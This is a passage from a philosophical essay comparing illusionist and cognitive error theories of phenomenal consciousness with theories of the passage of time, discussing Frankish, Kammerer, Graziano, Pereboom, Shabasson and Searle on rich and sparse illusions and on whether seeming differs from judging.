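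However, an illusionist has to work out what these states represent from the information they carry and how the rest of the mind uses it, not from how they feel. This may be an advantage, since people describe their experience of time so differently. But it also means she can't support her theory by saying her own experience doesn't feel as though time is passing.

Illusionists and cognitive error theorists may also help each other. Error theorists need a reason to trust perception more than people's beliefs about what they perceive. Frankish makes a similar distinction in his reply to Tartaglia, arguing that our perceptual systems evolved to track properties in the world, while introspection misrepresents experiences as having felt qualities. If introspection can be wrong about something as obvious as the feel of a pain, people's reports that they experience passage are weaker evidence that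 they do. But evolution also gives us little reason to trust perception about robust passage in particular.

An illusionist about consciousness could equally be a passage illusionist, because the man's auditory states could represent time as robustly passing even if they had no feel. Illusionism about consciousness therefore doesn't settle which of the two theories of time to accept.

### A cognitive error theory of consciousness

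Someone who applied cognitive error theory to phenomenal consciousness itself would hold that experiences have no felt qualities and that introspection doesn't represent them as having any. On this view, people falsely believe that their experiences have felt qualities and that they find these qualities when they introspect. These two beliefs would correspond to the beliefs that time robustly passes and that we experience it passing.

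Mandik (2016), in *Meta-Illusionism and Qualia Quietism*, comes close to this position. He denies both that phenomenal properties exist and that people are under the illusion that they do. When he looks at something green, it seems to him that he is having a visual experience of green, but it does not seem to him that the experience has properties that are magical or violate the laws of nature. He suspects that only people who have studied the philosophy of mind would describe their experiences as having such properties.

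Mandik also complains that nobody has explained what the illusion is supposed to be an illusion of. Philosophers explain "phenomenal" using words such as "qualitative" and "what-it's-like", and then explain those words using "phenomenal". A realist can at least tell people to look inward and notice properties like *that*. Illusionists can't, because they think there are no such properties to notice. Mandik concludes that these words have too little content to make it worth asserting or denying that phenomenal properties exist. He calls this view "qualia quietism".

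An illusionist could answer that experiences only have to seem to have a simple quality when we introspect, not a magical one, and that we may need philosophy or neuroscience to realise that nothing physical matches it. Mandik thinks his objection also applies to words such as "intrinsic". It is more convincing there than for "simple", since many people who have never studied philosophy would probably agree that the look of green doesn't seem to have parts.

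Mandik is not quite a cognitive error theorist about consciousness. An error theorist would say that people in general have a false belief about their experiences, but Mandik describes belief in phenomenal properties as a "weird belief" that some philosophically educated people claim to have. If "phenomenal" has as little content as he says, it is also unclear what the false belief would be. His view is more like one Miller mentions in discussing time, that some philosophers are mistaken about their experience but ordinary people are not.

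Garfield may be a better example. Frankish reports that Garfield thinks we come to believe in phenomenal properties by mistaking properties of external objects for properties of the sensory systems we use to perceive them. Someone looking at a lawn sees that the grass is green, but wrongly takes the greenness to be a quality of her experience. Anyone could make this mistake, even if introspection doesn't represent the experience as green. If Garfield also denies that introspection ever represents felt qualities, he has a cognitive error theory of consciousness, although Frankish counts him as an illusionist.

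A cognitive error theory has to explain why people who stop believing in phenomenal properties still feel strongly inclined to believe in them. An illusionist can say that introspection keeps misrepresenting their experiences, but an error theorist needs another explanation, perhaps that the belief is a very old habit, or that we make the mistake again each time we have an experience such as seeing a lawn.

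The psychologist Susan Blackmore has a more limited theory, which she calls *delusionism*. She thinks we wrongly believe that we have a continuous stream of conscious experiences and a lasting self that observes it. Whenever we check, we find an experience, so we conclude that experiences were there all along. According to Frankish, she seems to accept that we do have conscious sensations when we check. If so, her theory has the same structure as a cognitive error theory of the passage of time, in which the experiences are real but we have a false belief about them.

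Frankish doubts that this position is stable. If there are moments of phenomenal consciousness, some property of the brain presumably makes them conscious. We could then, in principle, find out whether there is a continuous stream by checking whether the brain also has this property when the person isn't introspecting. But Blackmore thinks that neither neuroscience nor introspection can settle whether there is a stream. She could answer that nobody yet knows which property to look for, but that would only show that we can't yet tell.

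### Illusions about objects

Illusionists normally say that introspection misrepresents our experiences. But some philosophers think that experience is *transparent*, which means that when we attend to our experiences, we are aware only of what they are experiences of. We find redness on the surface of a tomato and pain in a foot, but no further quality in the experience. If experience is transparent, it is hard to see how introspection could represent an experience as reddish.

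Frankish therefore describes an alternative called *outward-looking illusionism*, on which vision represents a tomato as having two kinds of colour. One is a real physical property of its surface, and the other is a phenomenal colour, which the tomato does not have. Frankish cites a view of this kind from the philosopher Richard Hall, who has written about phenomenal properties as "dummy properties".

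Outward-looking illusionism resembles passage illusionism because both hold that perceptual experience misrepresents the world. But outward-looking illusionists deny that phenomenal qualities exist in either objects or experiences, so their view is a form of strong illusionism. Frankish regards it as a variant of the usual illusionist view that differs mainly in where the illusory qualities seem to be.

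It does change what introspection gets wrong, though. If vision represents the tomato as having a phenomenal colour, a woman who introspects and says that the tomato looks that way to her is describing her experience accurately. She goes wrong only if she then says that her *experience* has a reddish quality, which would be a false belief about experience much like the one Garfield describes. Frankish also mentions a mixed view, based on Humphrey's work, on which we first misrepresent features of our experiences as phenomenal and then attribute those properties to objects.

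An outward-looking illusionist could consistently accept a cognitive error theory of passage, but she could not use one of the main arguments for it, which presumes that perception is usually accurate. She already thinks that vision misrepresents every coloured thing we see, so she should not be very surprised if perception also misrepresented time.

### Two reports

Suppose a woman says, "Time is flowing past me." If she only means that the afternoon is going by, everyone can agree with her. If she means that time robustly passes, passage illusionists and cognitive error theorists both think she is wrong. They disagree if she adds, "At least, that's how I experience it." Passage illusionists think this second claim is true, while error theorists think it is another mistake. Torrengo would say that something about her experience does flow, although her experience doesn't represent time as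 flowing.

Prosser would explain the woman's mistake differently. Miller classifies him as an illusionist about our experience of time, but notes that Prosser thinks we have an illusory experience of an enduring self, not of robust passage. On his view, her mistake has more to do with the word "me" than with "flowing", because she represents herself as something that endures while events go by.

When someone says that time seems to pass, the distinction between weak and strong illusionism is relevant only if she means that her experience has a flowing feel. A weak illusionist can accept that it has one but doubt that the feel is as private or mysterious as it seems, whereas a strong illusionist will say that it has no such feel. Neither view settles whether time passes or whether experience represents it as passing.

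She then picks up a tomato and says, "This red has a quality I can't describe." She may just mean she has no word for that shade, which is probably true and poses no philosophical problem. If she means the tomato has a special quality beyond its physical colour, Frankish will disagree. In *Phenomenal Consciousness*, an exchange with Tom Clark, he says that colours are physical properties of surfaces and light sources, and denies that there is also "some further, purely qualitative form of colour". An outward-looking illusionist can agree with him about the tomato and add that the woman has correctly described how it looks to her.

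She may instead be talking about her experience. A weak illusionist says that it has a quality, but that someone who knew enough about the brain could describe it. A strong illusionist says that it has no such quality, though she may be right that she can't describe what introspection presents to her. Frankish suggests that introspection represents many complicated features of a sensory state, including its effects on our thoughts and emotions, as one simple feel. If so, she can't find parts to describe because introspection doesn't represent them.

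If a woman looking at a tomato says that her experience has a reddish quality, a cognitive error theorist about consciousness will say that introspection doesn't present her with any such quality, and that perhaps she has mistaken the tomato's colour for a quality of her experience. Passage illusionism and cognitive error theories of passage don't cover this case, although Paul, who believes in a "redness quale", would probably agree with the woman that there is such a quality. Asking her to pick out a matching shade of paint wouldn't help us decide between these views, because they are all compatible with her being able to do it.

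## Incorrect and incomplete introspection

Illusionists agree that introspection misleads us about our experiences, but they disagree about how. Introspection might represent an experience as having a quality it lacks, or it might just leave out a great deal about the experience, so that we draw the wrong conclusion ourselves. *How rich is the illusion of consciousness?* uses this distinction to sort illusionist theories. The distinction also helps to show what sort of mistake cognitive error theorists attribute to people.

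### The headless woman

David Armstrong's *The headless woman illusion and the defence of materialism* (1968) compares introspection to an old stage trick. A woman stands against a dark background with a black cloth over her head. The audience can't see her head, and some of them may conclude that she doesn't have one. Opponents of materialism had pointed out that mental processes don't appear to be physical processes in the brain. Armstrong replied that we should expect this even if materialism is true, because people easily mistake not perceiving that something is so for perceiving that it isn't. In his view, when we introspect, we don't perceive that our experiences are brain processes, and we wrongly think we perceive that they aren't.

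Kammerer calls the headless woman trick a *sparse illusion*. What the audience sees is incomplete but correct, and nothing they learn will change it, because the cloth still hides the woman's head. Their mistake is to infer that she has no head, which they can stop doing once they know how the trick works. In a *rich illusion*, the representation that learning cannot change is itself incorrect. For example, someone looking at a hologram of a cat has a visual representation of a solid cat in front of her. Kammerer compares rich illusions to lies of commission and sparse illusions to lies of omission.

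The headless woman may not be a clear case of a sparse illusion, though. Armstrong himself says that it "looks to the spectator as if she has no head", and she might still look that way to someone who knows about the cloth. If vision represents the dark background as continuing above her shoulders, it represents something false, and the illusion is at least partly rich. The illusion is sparse only if vision leaves open what is above her shoulders. Introspection raises the same difficulty, because it is hard to tell whether an experience seems to lack hidden structure or merely doesn't seem to have it.

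An error can also be neither rich nor sparse. Suppose a football fan has a clear view of a fair tackle by an opposing player and judges that it was a foul. Nothing important is missing from what he sees, but he gets it wrong because he wants his team to win. Kammerer allows for illusions like this, in which people misjudge something because of their prior beliefs or values, but he thinks few, if any, major illusionist theories propose an illusion of this kind. The error would also have to resist correction to some degree, or he would count it as an ordinary false belief.

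### Pereboom's qualitative inaccuracy hypothesis

Kammerer's main example of a rich-illusion theory is Derk Pereboom's *qualitative inaccuracy hypothesis*, according to which introspection works rather like perception. When someone looks at a tomato, her introspective mechanism detects her visual state but represents it as having a reddish qualitative nature that the state lacks. The mechanism is hard-wired, so learning about the brain might change what she believes about her experience but would not change what introspection represents.

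In Pereboom's version of the hypothesis, phenomenal properties exist but introspection misrepresents their nature. In *Can you believe it?*, Kammerer suggests treating the properties that exist as quasi-phenomenal, which turns the hypothesis into a form of strong illusionism.

Pereboom doesn't speculate about which features of the introspective mechanism cause the error, or why we would have such a mechanism. This is a serious gap. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, vision gets the lengths of the lines wrong, but lines do have lengths, and being able to judge them is useful. It is harder to see why we would have evolved a complicated system for representing properties that nothing has.

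Nicholas Humphrey thinks the illusion of phenomenal consciousness evolved because it made our ancestors try harder to survive. On his account, they took their experiences to be eerie and otherworldly, which convinced them that their lives had special value. Kammerer objects that a strong desire to survive would have had the same effect more simply. Evolution doesn't always take the simplest route, but Humphrey would need some evidence that it took this more complicated one.

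### Graziano's attention schema

Signals in the brain compete with one another, and attention strengthens some of them so that they have more effect on the rest of the brain. In *Illusionism Big and Small* (2024), the neuroscientist Michael Graziano argues that the brain can control attention better if it has a model of what attention is doing. He calls this model the *attention schema* and compares it to the brain's model of the body. With your eyes closed, you can tell that your arm is raised, but not where its blood vessels run. The model of attention is also very simplified. It leaves out the neurons and the competition between signals, and depicts only a mind that has taken hold of something.

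Graziano imagines a man called Bob, who looks at an apple and says that he has a subjective experience of it. On this theory, his remark comes about as follows:

*attention to the apple → simplified model of that attention → belief that he has an experience → "I have a subjective experience of it"*

The model is essential because people can't report everything that is in their brains. Nobody can describe the pattern of blood flow in their brain by introspecting, for instance. Graziano thinks Bob's model is a model of attention because attention and reports of consciousness nearly always go together. A driver who says he wasn't conscious of a road sign almost certainly paid it no attention. Researchers can separate the two in the laboratory, but only with difficulty. This close correlation makes attention a plausible candidate for what the model represents, but it doesn't show whether the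 model is incorrect or only incomplete.

Kammerer thinks that on Graziano's theory introspection is only incomplete, not incorrect. Graziano compares consciousness to white light, which looks simple and pure but is a mixture of all the colours of the spectrum. He says this is why most people found Newton's theory so hard to accept. On the sparse reading of this comparison, vision doesn't represent white light as unmixed. People infer that it is unmixed because they can't see any parts. Similarly, the attention schema represents a simple relation of awareness, and people infer that there is nothing more to it. According to Kammerer, Graziano told him in conversation that he preferred this reading.

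Kammerer reads Dennett in much the same way. One of Dennett's examples is the cuteness of babies, which people tend to regard as a simple quality that makes them want to cuddle the baby. Dennett thinks a baby's cuteness is really a complex disposition to produce such reactions.

Graziano's recent account is harder to classify. He used to reject the name "illusionism", but he now describes his theory as openly illusionist. He still prefers "caricature" to "illusion", because a caricature is a distorted picture of something real. He says that the model is automatic, that Bob "can't help it", and that the model depicts attention as "an amorphous, mental essence". The brain contains no such essence, so the model is incorrect as well as incomplete. If people can't change the model either, it meets Kammerer's definition of a rich illusion. Graziano could reply that "amorphous" only means that the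 model doesn't specify any parts, which would make the illusion sparse. Kammerer isn't entirely consistent about this, since in *Can you believe it?* he says that the attention schema "inaccurately depicts" our attentional processes.

Graziano also rejects what he calls "hard illusionism", the view that the brain's model of consciousness corresponds to nothing. He thinks evolution is unlikely to have given almost everyone a model of nothing. This is consistent with Frankish's strong illusionism, because Frankish also thinks introspection responds to something real, namely quasi-phenomenal properties.

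### Shabasson's inference theory

Shabasson (2021), in *Illusionism about Phenomenal Consciousness*, tries to explain the illusion without supposing that introspection represents felt qualities at all. He relies on three hypotheses:

- *Introspective opacity:* a person can't introspect the brain process that classifies her sensory states.
- *The infallibility intuition:* it seems to her that she can't be wrong about how she classifies them. She may be wrong that a tomato is red, but not that it looks red to her.
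- *The justification constraint:* when she judges that something is so, she also believes, at least tacitly, that she is justified in judging it.

Suppose she looks at a tomato, and a process in her brain identifies her visual state as one of the kind that red things normally cause. She becomes disposed to say that she is having a reddish experience. Shabasson thinks that she then makes an unconscious inference, roughly as follows:

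1. I can't be wrong that I am having a reddish experience.
2. If I am having one, there is some property that justifies my judgement.
3. So that property, phenomenal redness, is present.

The physical make-up of her sensory state led to her judgement, but she has no access to this, so she infers that some other property justifies it. When she looks at grass, she needs a different justification and infers a different property. Both properties seem simple, so she assumes she can tell them apart only because she has grasped what each is like. She doesn't notice making these inferences, so it seems to her that she is directly acquainted with the properties.

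Shabasson's explanation might apply too widely, because people also can't introspect the process by which they know their own beliefs. Someone asked whether she believes that Paris is in France will answer confidently and assume that her answer is justified, but she won't infer that her belief has a special felt quality. Shabasson could reply that people can check what they believe in other ways, such as by noticing how they act, so they don't regard themselves as infallible about it. The theory would then rely heavily on the infallibility intuition.

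Shabasson suggests that we have the intuition that we can't be wrong about our experiences because we can take a second look at a tomato but not at the process that classifies our experiences. He also suggests that the intuition comes from a part of the mind that our other beliefs can't affect. If a brain scan showed someone that she had misclassified an experience, she might stop believing that she was infallible, but it would still seem to her that she couldn't be wrong. Shabasson admits that this explanation is speculative and says his theory needs only the intuition. But without an explanation like this, he can't show that the illusion would survive correction.

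Kammerer classified an earlier draft of Shabasson's theory as a sparse-illusion view. Shabasson says the finished version is a rich-illusion view, because people can't stop making the unconscious inference whatever they come to believe. Kammerer's definition seems to allow this, since he says a theory with an impenetrable inference would arguably count as rich. But Shabasson's theory is rich in a very different way from Pereboom's, which holds that introspection misrepresents experience. Shabasson holds that people misjudge their experience and can't get rid of the inclination to do so, which is already quite close to a cognitive error theory.

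### Kammerer's argument against sparse illusions

Kammerer argues that if consciousness is an illusion, it is not a sparse one:

1. If the illusion is sparse, we should be no more reluctant to accept that our experiences are physical than to accept that our other incomplete representations are incomplete.
2. We are much more reluctant.
3. So the illusion is not sparse.

His other examples of incomplete representations are the ones that Dennett and Graziano use, such as computer icons, cuteness and white light. To support the second premise, he says that he may be a convinced physicalist but still finds it "incredibly hard" to think that what he introspects is physical, although he has no such trouble with icons.

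He also cites a survey, published in 2013, of 3,226 people, most of them academic philosophers or graduate students. Of these, 56 per cent accepted or leaned towards physicalism about the mind, and 27 per cent favoured anti-physicalism. About 59 per cent thought that zombies were at least conceivable. By contrast, almost no educated adult denies that white light is a mixture.

The survey is weaker evidence than it looks, because some philosophers reject physicalism on the basis of arguments, and many people have religious or moral reasons to care whether the mind is physical, whereas nobody has much at stake in the theory of white light. The resistance that some physicalists still feel is better evidence for the second premise.

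The best reply is probably to reject the first premise because the comparison is unfair. People who learn about white light can watch a prism split it into colours, and people who learn about computers can find out what an icon stands for. But people have learned only that introspection leaves out something about experience, and nobody can yet fully explain what is missing. An audience that heard only "there's more to this woman than you can see" might be puzzled for a long time. Perhaps the resistance would fade if neuroscientists could fill in the missing details.

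Kammerer says elsewhere that people could easily picture white light as a mixture of colours even before they believed it was one. That is a fair point, but people learn much more about white light from being told it is "a mixture of colours" than about an experience from being told it is "a complex brain process". So a sparse-illusion theorist can still resist the argument, though only by relying on what future science will explain.

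Kammerer considers other ways to rescue sparse-illusion theories. One could say that people can't stop inferring that their experiences have no hidden nature, or that introspection represents its picture of an experience as complete. He argues that both would turn the theory into a rich-illusion view, which seems right.

Another possible view is that introspection is merely incomplete, and that people resist physicalism because they already believe the mind is immaterial. Kammerer replies that if new information can change this belief, it is unclear why the resistance should last, and if it can't, the theory includes a rich illusion after all. This reply is a little hasty, since a belief can be open to argument and still last a lifetime because so much else depends on it. But that does little to explain why someone like Kammerer, who has given up the belief, still feels the resistance.

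Rich-illusion theorists can explain his situation more easily. On their view, the claim that experiences are physical contradicts what introspection represents, so the conflict remains however much people learn. On a sparse view, the same claim only adds to what introspection represents, so we would expect people to get used to it.

### Why illusionism seems absurd

A rich illusion can still be easy to recognise as one. Everyone who measures the Müller-Lyer lines accepts that they are equal, but many people find the suggestion that consciousness is an illusion absurd. Kammerer calls the problem of explaining this difference the *illusion meta-problem*. It concerns resistance to illusionism itself, whereas his argument against sparse illusions concerns resistance to physicalism.

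He illustrates it with two beliefs. He is very confident that he has two hands, and it would take a lot of evidence to change his mind, but he can easily imagine that he is an armless person who is dreaming. He is also confident that he is having a visual experience of a friend's red dress, but he can hardly make sense of only seeming to have this experience, because seeming to have it appears to be enough for having it.

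Kammerer thinks that Graziano's comparison with white light can't explain this difference. If introspection strongly disposes us to believe that we are conscious, we should find illusionism very implausible, but not necessarily incoherent. One possible explanation is that we can't think of an alternative yet, just as people in the eighteenth century couldn't say how space might fail to obey Euclid's geometry. Kammerer replies that those people could still entertain, as Kant did, the general idea that space as it appears is not how things are in themselves, whereas illusionism puzzles us even when we consider it in very general terms.

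Pereboom tries to show that errors of introspection are less strange than they sound. In an example he takes from the philosopher Christopher Hill, members of a fraternity show a student a razor, blindfold him and tell him they are about to cut his throat, then touch it with an icicle. For a moment he believes he is in pain, and then he realises he only feels cold. Pereboom thinks that introspection briefly misrepresented the cold as pain. Kammerer thinks it is more natural to say that the student felt cold and misjudged it because he was expecting pain. If it had seemed to him in every way that he was in pain, most of us would say he really was in pain for a second.

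Shabasson (2024), in *Having Experience and Knowing Experience*, illustrates the same intuition with an imaginary machine. It can put you in agony for ten minutes while making that state seem intensely pleasant to you, or put you in pleasure that seems agonising. He bets that you would choose the agony that seems pleasant. If so, you care only about how the state seems, and it is hard to see how the state is still agony. Shabasson uses this in an argument against phenomenal realism, but it also shows why illusionism is so hard to take in, since people don't ordinarily separate how a pain feels from how it seems to feel.

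Pereboom also suggests that we resist illusionism because we have no independent way to check introspection, whereas we can check the Müller-Lyer lines with a ruler. Kammerer answers with a thought experiment about physicists who use all the gold on Earth to build the only detector of a new particle. They can't check the detector against anything else, but they can easily imagine that it is faulty.

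Joseph Levine objected that physicists know how detectors go wrong, while we have no real idea how introspection works. So Kammerer imagines visiting aliens who leave a detector behind. Nobody knows how it works or what exactly it detects, but people can still wonder whether it is broken. These examples show that a claim of error need not seem absurd, even when people can't check a detector independently and don't know how it works.

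Shabasson has a more promising explanation of why illusionism seems absurd and not just unlikely. On his theory, people infer that phenomenal properties exist from premises they regard as certain, so denying them sounds like a contradiction. By contrast, most people think it wildly improbable that they live in a simulation like the one in the film *The Matrix*, but the idea doesn't contradict anything they regard as certain. Shabasson's explanation depends on people really making the inference he describes.

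Kammerer (2019), in *The illusion of conscious experience*, offers a new theory of introspection to explain why illusionism seems so absurd. He suggests that introspection represents experiences as states whose appearance and reality are the same. When we try to think that an experience only appears to have a feel, that thought conflicts with what introspection represents.

Realists who believe in acquaintance have a much simpler explanation for why illusionism seems absurd, which is that we are directly aware of how our experiences feel. Liu (2020), in *Explaining the Intuition of Revelation*, sketches a similar explanation for the intuition that experience reveals the essence of phenomenal properties, which is that the intuition is true. Not every realist can give this kind of explanation. As Kammerer points out, realists who think introspection works more like perception also have to explain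 why it seems impossible to be wrong.

Kammerer argues that if illusionists could explain why their view seems absurd, and had good independent reasons to accept it, its apparent absurdity would not count against it. That seems fair, but the explanation would only remove an objection to the view.

### The same categories applied to time

Kammerer's categories are for illusionist theories of consciousness, and neither he nor Miller and her colleagues apply them to explanations of the passage of time. If we extend his definitions to time, passage illusionism is a rich-illusion view, because experience itself misrepresents time. Miller and her colleagues' explanations seem to belong in the third category. Inferentialists trace the error to a prior belief that time passes, and misdescriptionists trace it to the way people talk. Neither group attributes the error to something missing from experience.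 Misdescriptionism fits less neatly, since Kammerer mentions prior beliefs and values but not language, although he doesn't claim that his list is complete.

A sparse explanation is also possible. We don't perceive last Tuesday or next Tuesday. Someone might slip from "I don't perceive those days as real" to "I perceive that those days aren't real", just as the audience does with the woman's head. She would then believe that her experience singles out one time as objectively present. To arrive at robust passage, she would also have to conclude that this time keeps changing. This explanation differs from the one Miller and her colleagues propose because it traces the mistake to a gap in what she perceives, not to a prior belief or a metaphor.

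Inferentialism could also turn out to be a rich-illusion theory. If nothing people learned could stop them from making the unconscious inference, the theory would have much the same structure as Shabasson's. To classify it, we would need to know how people respond when they learn they were wrong.

### When people accept the correction

If an illusion is rich, a person can accept that she was wrong, but the incorrect representation and some inclination to believe it remain. If the illusion is sparse, the incomplete representation remains, but she should gradually stop drawing the wrong conclusion from it. Whether an error in the third category persists depends on its cause. The football fan might judge the tackle correctly if he stopped caring who won, but hearing that he is biased may make no difference.

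Paul no longer believes in robust passage but still believes she experiences it, so her case can't show what happens to people who accept the error theorists' correction. Braddon-Mitchell agrees with the error theorists and finds no robust passage in his experience, which is what we would expect if the error is a belief that people can give up. But he may never have made the error. We would learn more from people who once felt sure they experienced time passing and then changed their minds. Even they might relapse if misdescriptionism is true, because they would still hear and use the same metaphors every day.

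The evidence about consciousness is no clearer. Frankish generally expects the illusion to persist, but in *Phenomenal Consciousness* he says that "with practice" we might overcome the tendency to think of our experiences as having qualitative feels, and still recognise the experiences when they occur. If practice removed the impression completely, the illusion would not be rich. But people might learn to think of their experiences differently while introspection went on misrepresenting them. Philosophers' own reports don't settle the matter, since Kammerer says he still feels the pull of the illusion and Mandik says he doesn't.

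An impression that lasts for a few days or weeks after the correction shows very little, since it might just be a habit. Even if it lasts for decades, this doesn't show where it came from. Kammerer allows that people could acquire a rich illusion in childhood, for example from cultural or religious ideas, as long as they can't unlearn it as adults. A child who often hears that time flies might come to represent her experience in a way that no later argument could change. Misdescriptionists would then be right that language caused the error, but the error would be more than a false belief. A better test would be to ask people who have accepted the error theorists' view how strongly time still seems to pass, and ask them again several years later.

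## Whether an illusion about experience is more than a false belief

Someone who stops believing in phenomenal properties may still feel strongly inclined to believe in them. Illusionists attribute this inclination to an illusion that they think outlasts the belief, but they have to say what the illusion is. It can't be a phenomenal feel, since they deny that such feels exist. If it is only a belief, or an inclination to believe, it is hard to see how illusionism differs from a cognitive error theory. Many philosophers think illusionism fails before this problem arises, because it makes no sense to say that consciousness merely appears to exist.

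### Searle's objection

Searle (1995), in *The Mystery of Consciousness*, a review of Dennett's *Consciousness Explained* and several other books, asks readers to pinch their forearms. Neurons fire between the skin and the brain, the reader feels a mild pain, and she becomes disposed to say "I felt a pinch" if asked. According to Searle, Dennett accepts that the neurons fire and that the reader acquires this disposition, but denies that there is any feeling.

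Searle thinks science could not show that pains are an illusion in the way it showed that sunsets are. Astronomers explained why the sun appears to sink below the horizon without denying that it appears to. With a pain, the appearance itself is what needs explaining, because "where consciousness is concerned the existence of the appearance is the reality". Saul Kripke had already made much the same point in a line that Frankish quotes, which denies that there is any appearance "beyond the mental phenomenon itself".

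Maung (2023), in *The Paradox of Phenomenal Judgement and the Case Against Illusionism*, discusses a short version by William Seager, who calls it the "obvious argument":

1. If consciousness is an illusion, it only seems to exist.
2. If anything seems to exist, that seeming is a state of consciousness.
3. So consciousness exists.

Illusionists accept the first premise, which simply states their view, so they have to reject the second.

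Searle accepts that people can make mistakes about their experiences, citing phantom limb pain. He denies only that we could be wrong about having experiences at all. He could therefore accept a cognitive error theory of the passage of time, on which people do have experiences of time but are wrong about what those experiences represent.

Dennett and Searle continued the argument in letters to The New York Review of Books. Dennett wrote that consciousness will remain a mystery until we find some "dead obvious intuition" about it and show that the intuition is false. His candidate was our conviction that we know what we are talking about when we talk about the feeling of pain. Searle answered that an intuition can be false only where how things seem differs from how they are, and that there is no such difference here.

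### Two ways of seeming greenish

Frankish thinks that the objection works only if "seeming to have a greenish experience" changes its meaning between the premises. If the phrase means having an inner experience with a greenish feel, the second premise is true, but illusionists don't accept the first. If it means representing oneself as having a greenish experience, illusionists accept the first premise but have no reason to accept the second, since a person can represent herself as being followed when nobody is there.

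A critic could say that introspection can't create the illusion of a greenish feel unless the introspective representation feels greenish too. Frankish denies this. He thinks that what the representation is about depends on its causes or its role in the mind, not on any feel. He admits that illusionists still have to explain how this works, but they would have to do so even without Searle's objection.

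Frankish also discusses a subtler version, which some remarks by the philosopher Martine Nida-Rümelin suggested to him. If I doubt that there is a green patch in front of me, I can retreat to saying there seems to be one. I can't retreat further, since "there seems to seem to be a green patch" is no more cautious. So reports of how things seem appear to leave no room for error.

Frankish agrees that we have no everyday way of correcting such reports when people make them sincerely and carefully. But being cautious about the world doesn't make someone an expert on her own mind. He borrows Dennett's suggestion that our authority over our experiences may be like a storyteller's authority over her story. Nobody can correct a novelist about the colour of her hero's eyes, because she invents them rather than observing them.

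In *Not Disillusioned*, Frankish reports a similar argument by Amber Ross against realists. She argues that real properties don't depend on what we believe about them, so if my beliefs about how an experience feels help to determine how it feels, then the feel is more like something in a fiction than a real property. Searle could reply that he identifies the pain with the experience of feeling it, not with a belief about it, and that the belief depends on the pain. Ross's argument works better against realists who think that we can't have false beliefs about our current experiences, since they need to explain why those beliefs always match how the experiences feel.

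Frankish accepts a weaker version of the objection. If introspection represents a greenish feel, the person can't tell by introspection whether she is aware of such a feel or only seems to be.

### Would it appear like nothing?

Maung thinks that neither meaning of "seems" helps the illusionist. If seeming is a kind of experience, illusionism is incoherent for the reason Seager gives. If it is something cognitive, such as a judgement, Maung has two objections.

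He first points out that explaining why people judge that they are conscious doesn't show that they aren't. A thirsty man in a desert may believe out of wishful thinking that there is water ahead and still be right. The point is true, but Frankish uses the distinction between the two meanings to show that illusionism is coherent, not that it is correct. He has other arguments for believing it.

Maung's other objection is more serious. He argues that having no conscious experience and merely judging that one did would appear like nothing from the first-person point of view, as it would for a zombie. But our own minds plainly do appear like something to us. Maung adds that introducing an introspective representation wouldn't help. A representation with this first-person aspect would just be conscious experience under another name, and one without it couldn't explain why consciousness appears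 so "real and vivid", which is Frankish's own description of what illusionists have to explain.

Balog similarly objects that Frankish's functional reading of "what it is like" redefines the phrase, and that using it in his sense is just a fancy way of talking about function and representation.

An illusionist will say that the zombie's mind appears to the zombie exactly as ours appear to us. Maung's claim that this would appear like nothing is true only if "appear" already means something experiential. His objection therefore identifies a drawback of illusionism rather than a contradiction in it. Illusionists must understand words such as "vivid" entirely in terms of what a state does, and most people mean more than that when they call a pain vivid.

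Kammerer's explanation of why illusionism seems absurd also suggests why this objection is so tempting. He thinks that an innate part of the mind supplies us with a crude theory of experience, which we apply whenever we introspect. Frankish gives a simplified version of how this would lead to trouble:

1. In a misleading experience of a rose, you are affected just as you are in an accurate one, but there is no rose.
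2. So in a misleading experience of *an experience of red*, you would be affected just as you are in an accurate one, but you would have no experience of red.
3. An accurate experience of an experience of red includes having that experience of red.
4. So in the misleading case, you would both have the experience of red and not have it.

If we think about experience in this way without realising it, illusionism will seem contradictory to us even if it is true. Illusionists would then need a technical notion of illusion that doesn't come from the crude theory to state their view. Kammerer says he is describing a possible mechanism, not offering evidence that people have it.

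### Does the illusion need a feel of its own?

People who accept Frankish's distinction may still suspect that he has only moved the problem. If the reddish feel of seeing a tomato is an illusion, surely there is also something it is like to be under that illusion. If illusionists say that this is another illusion, we can ask what it is like to be under that one, and so on without end.

Frankish's answer in 2016 was to stop at the first step. The introspective representation has no feel, and he saw no need to say that it seems to have one. Pereboom thinks this won't do, because having the illusion does seem to be like something. As Frankish describes it, Pereboom's own answer has roughly these stages:

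1. A visual state represents the tomato.
2. Introspection misrepresents the visual state as reddish.
3. Introspection also misrepresents the *way it presents* the visual state as reddish.
4. Nothing represents stage 3 as reddish, so stage 3 doesn't seem to have a feel and needs no further illusion to explain it.

Frankish agrees that this avoids the regress. On his view, mental states seem to have feels only when we introspect them, and we can manage only a few layers of introspection. A person can attend to her experience of a tomato, and perhaps also to her attending, but she will soon lose track if she adds more layers.

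He doesn't see, though, why the third stage would happen, with introspection representing its own way of presenting an experience as having the same feel as the experience. A description of burnt toast doesn't smell of anything. He suggests that Kammerer's theory could make this stage unnecessary. When we try to imagine being under an illusion of reddishness, our crude theory of experience leads us to imagine a state that includes the original experience, with its apparent feel. The illusion may then seem to have its own feel only because of how we imagine it.

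This is simpler than Pereboom's answer, but it depends on Kammerer's speculative psychology. Either answer shows that illusionists needn't posit an endless series of illusions, but neither will satisfy someone who shares Maung's objection that the first representation must already have a feel.

### Is there any seeming besides judging?

So far, "introspective representation" has covered several things the illusion could consist in. Dennett's account is the most austere. In *Consciousness Explained* (1991), an imaginary critic distinguishes between judging that something seems pink and its *really* seeming pink, and Dennett replies that there is no difference. When something seems pink to you, you are only judging, "in one way or another", that something is the case. If he is right, the illusion that experiences have phenomenal properties consists in judging that they do.

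Taylor Carman finds it implausible that seeming is the same as judging. In *Dennett on seeming* (2007), he says that Dennett relies on people's uncertain reports about the fine detail of their experience. Carman thinks this uncertainty shows that such detail is hard to describe and perhaps has no definite description, but not that seeming is judging.

Maung takes another example from Charles Siewert. Someone looks at a white box while the light on it slowly changes from white to red. She judges throughout that the box is white, even as it comes to look redder. So how the box looks to her can't simply be her judgement about its colour. Dennett could reply that she also judges that the box *looks* redder. That may be true if she is paying attention to how it looks, but she may instead be thinking about what is inside the box.

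The Müller-Lyer figure raises the same problem more sharply, because the lines still look unequal to someone who has measured them and judges them equal. Dennett's phrase "in one way or another" allows him to say that part of her visual system judges the lines to be unequal while she judges otherwise. But a "judgement" that her visual system makes and she rejects is not a belief in the ordinary sense. Other philosophers would call it a perceptual representation.

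David Rosenthal raises a different difficulty in *Seeming to Seem*. He argues that Dennett's account rules out mental states that a person doesn't believe she is in. This conflicts with Dennett's own view that we can work out other people's mental states whether or not those states are conscious.

### An inner perception

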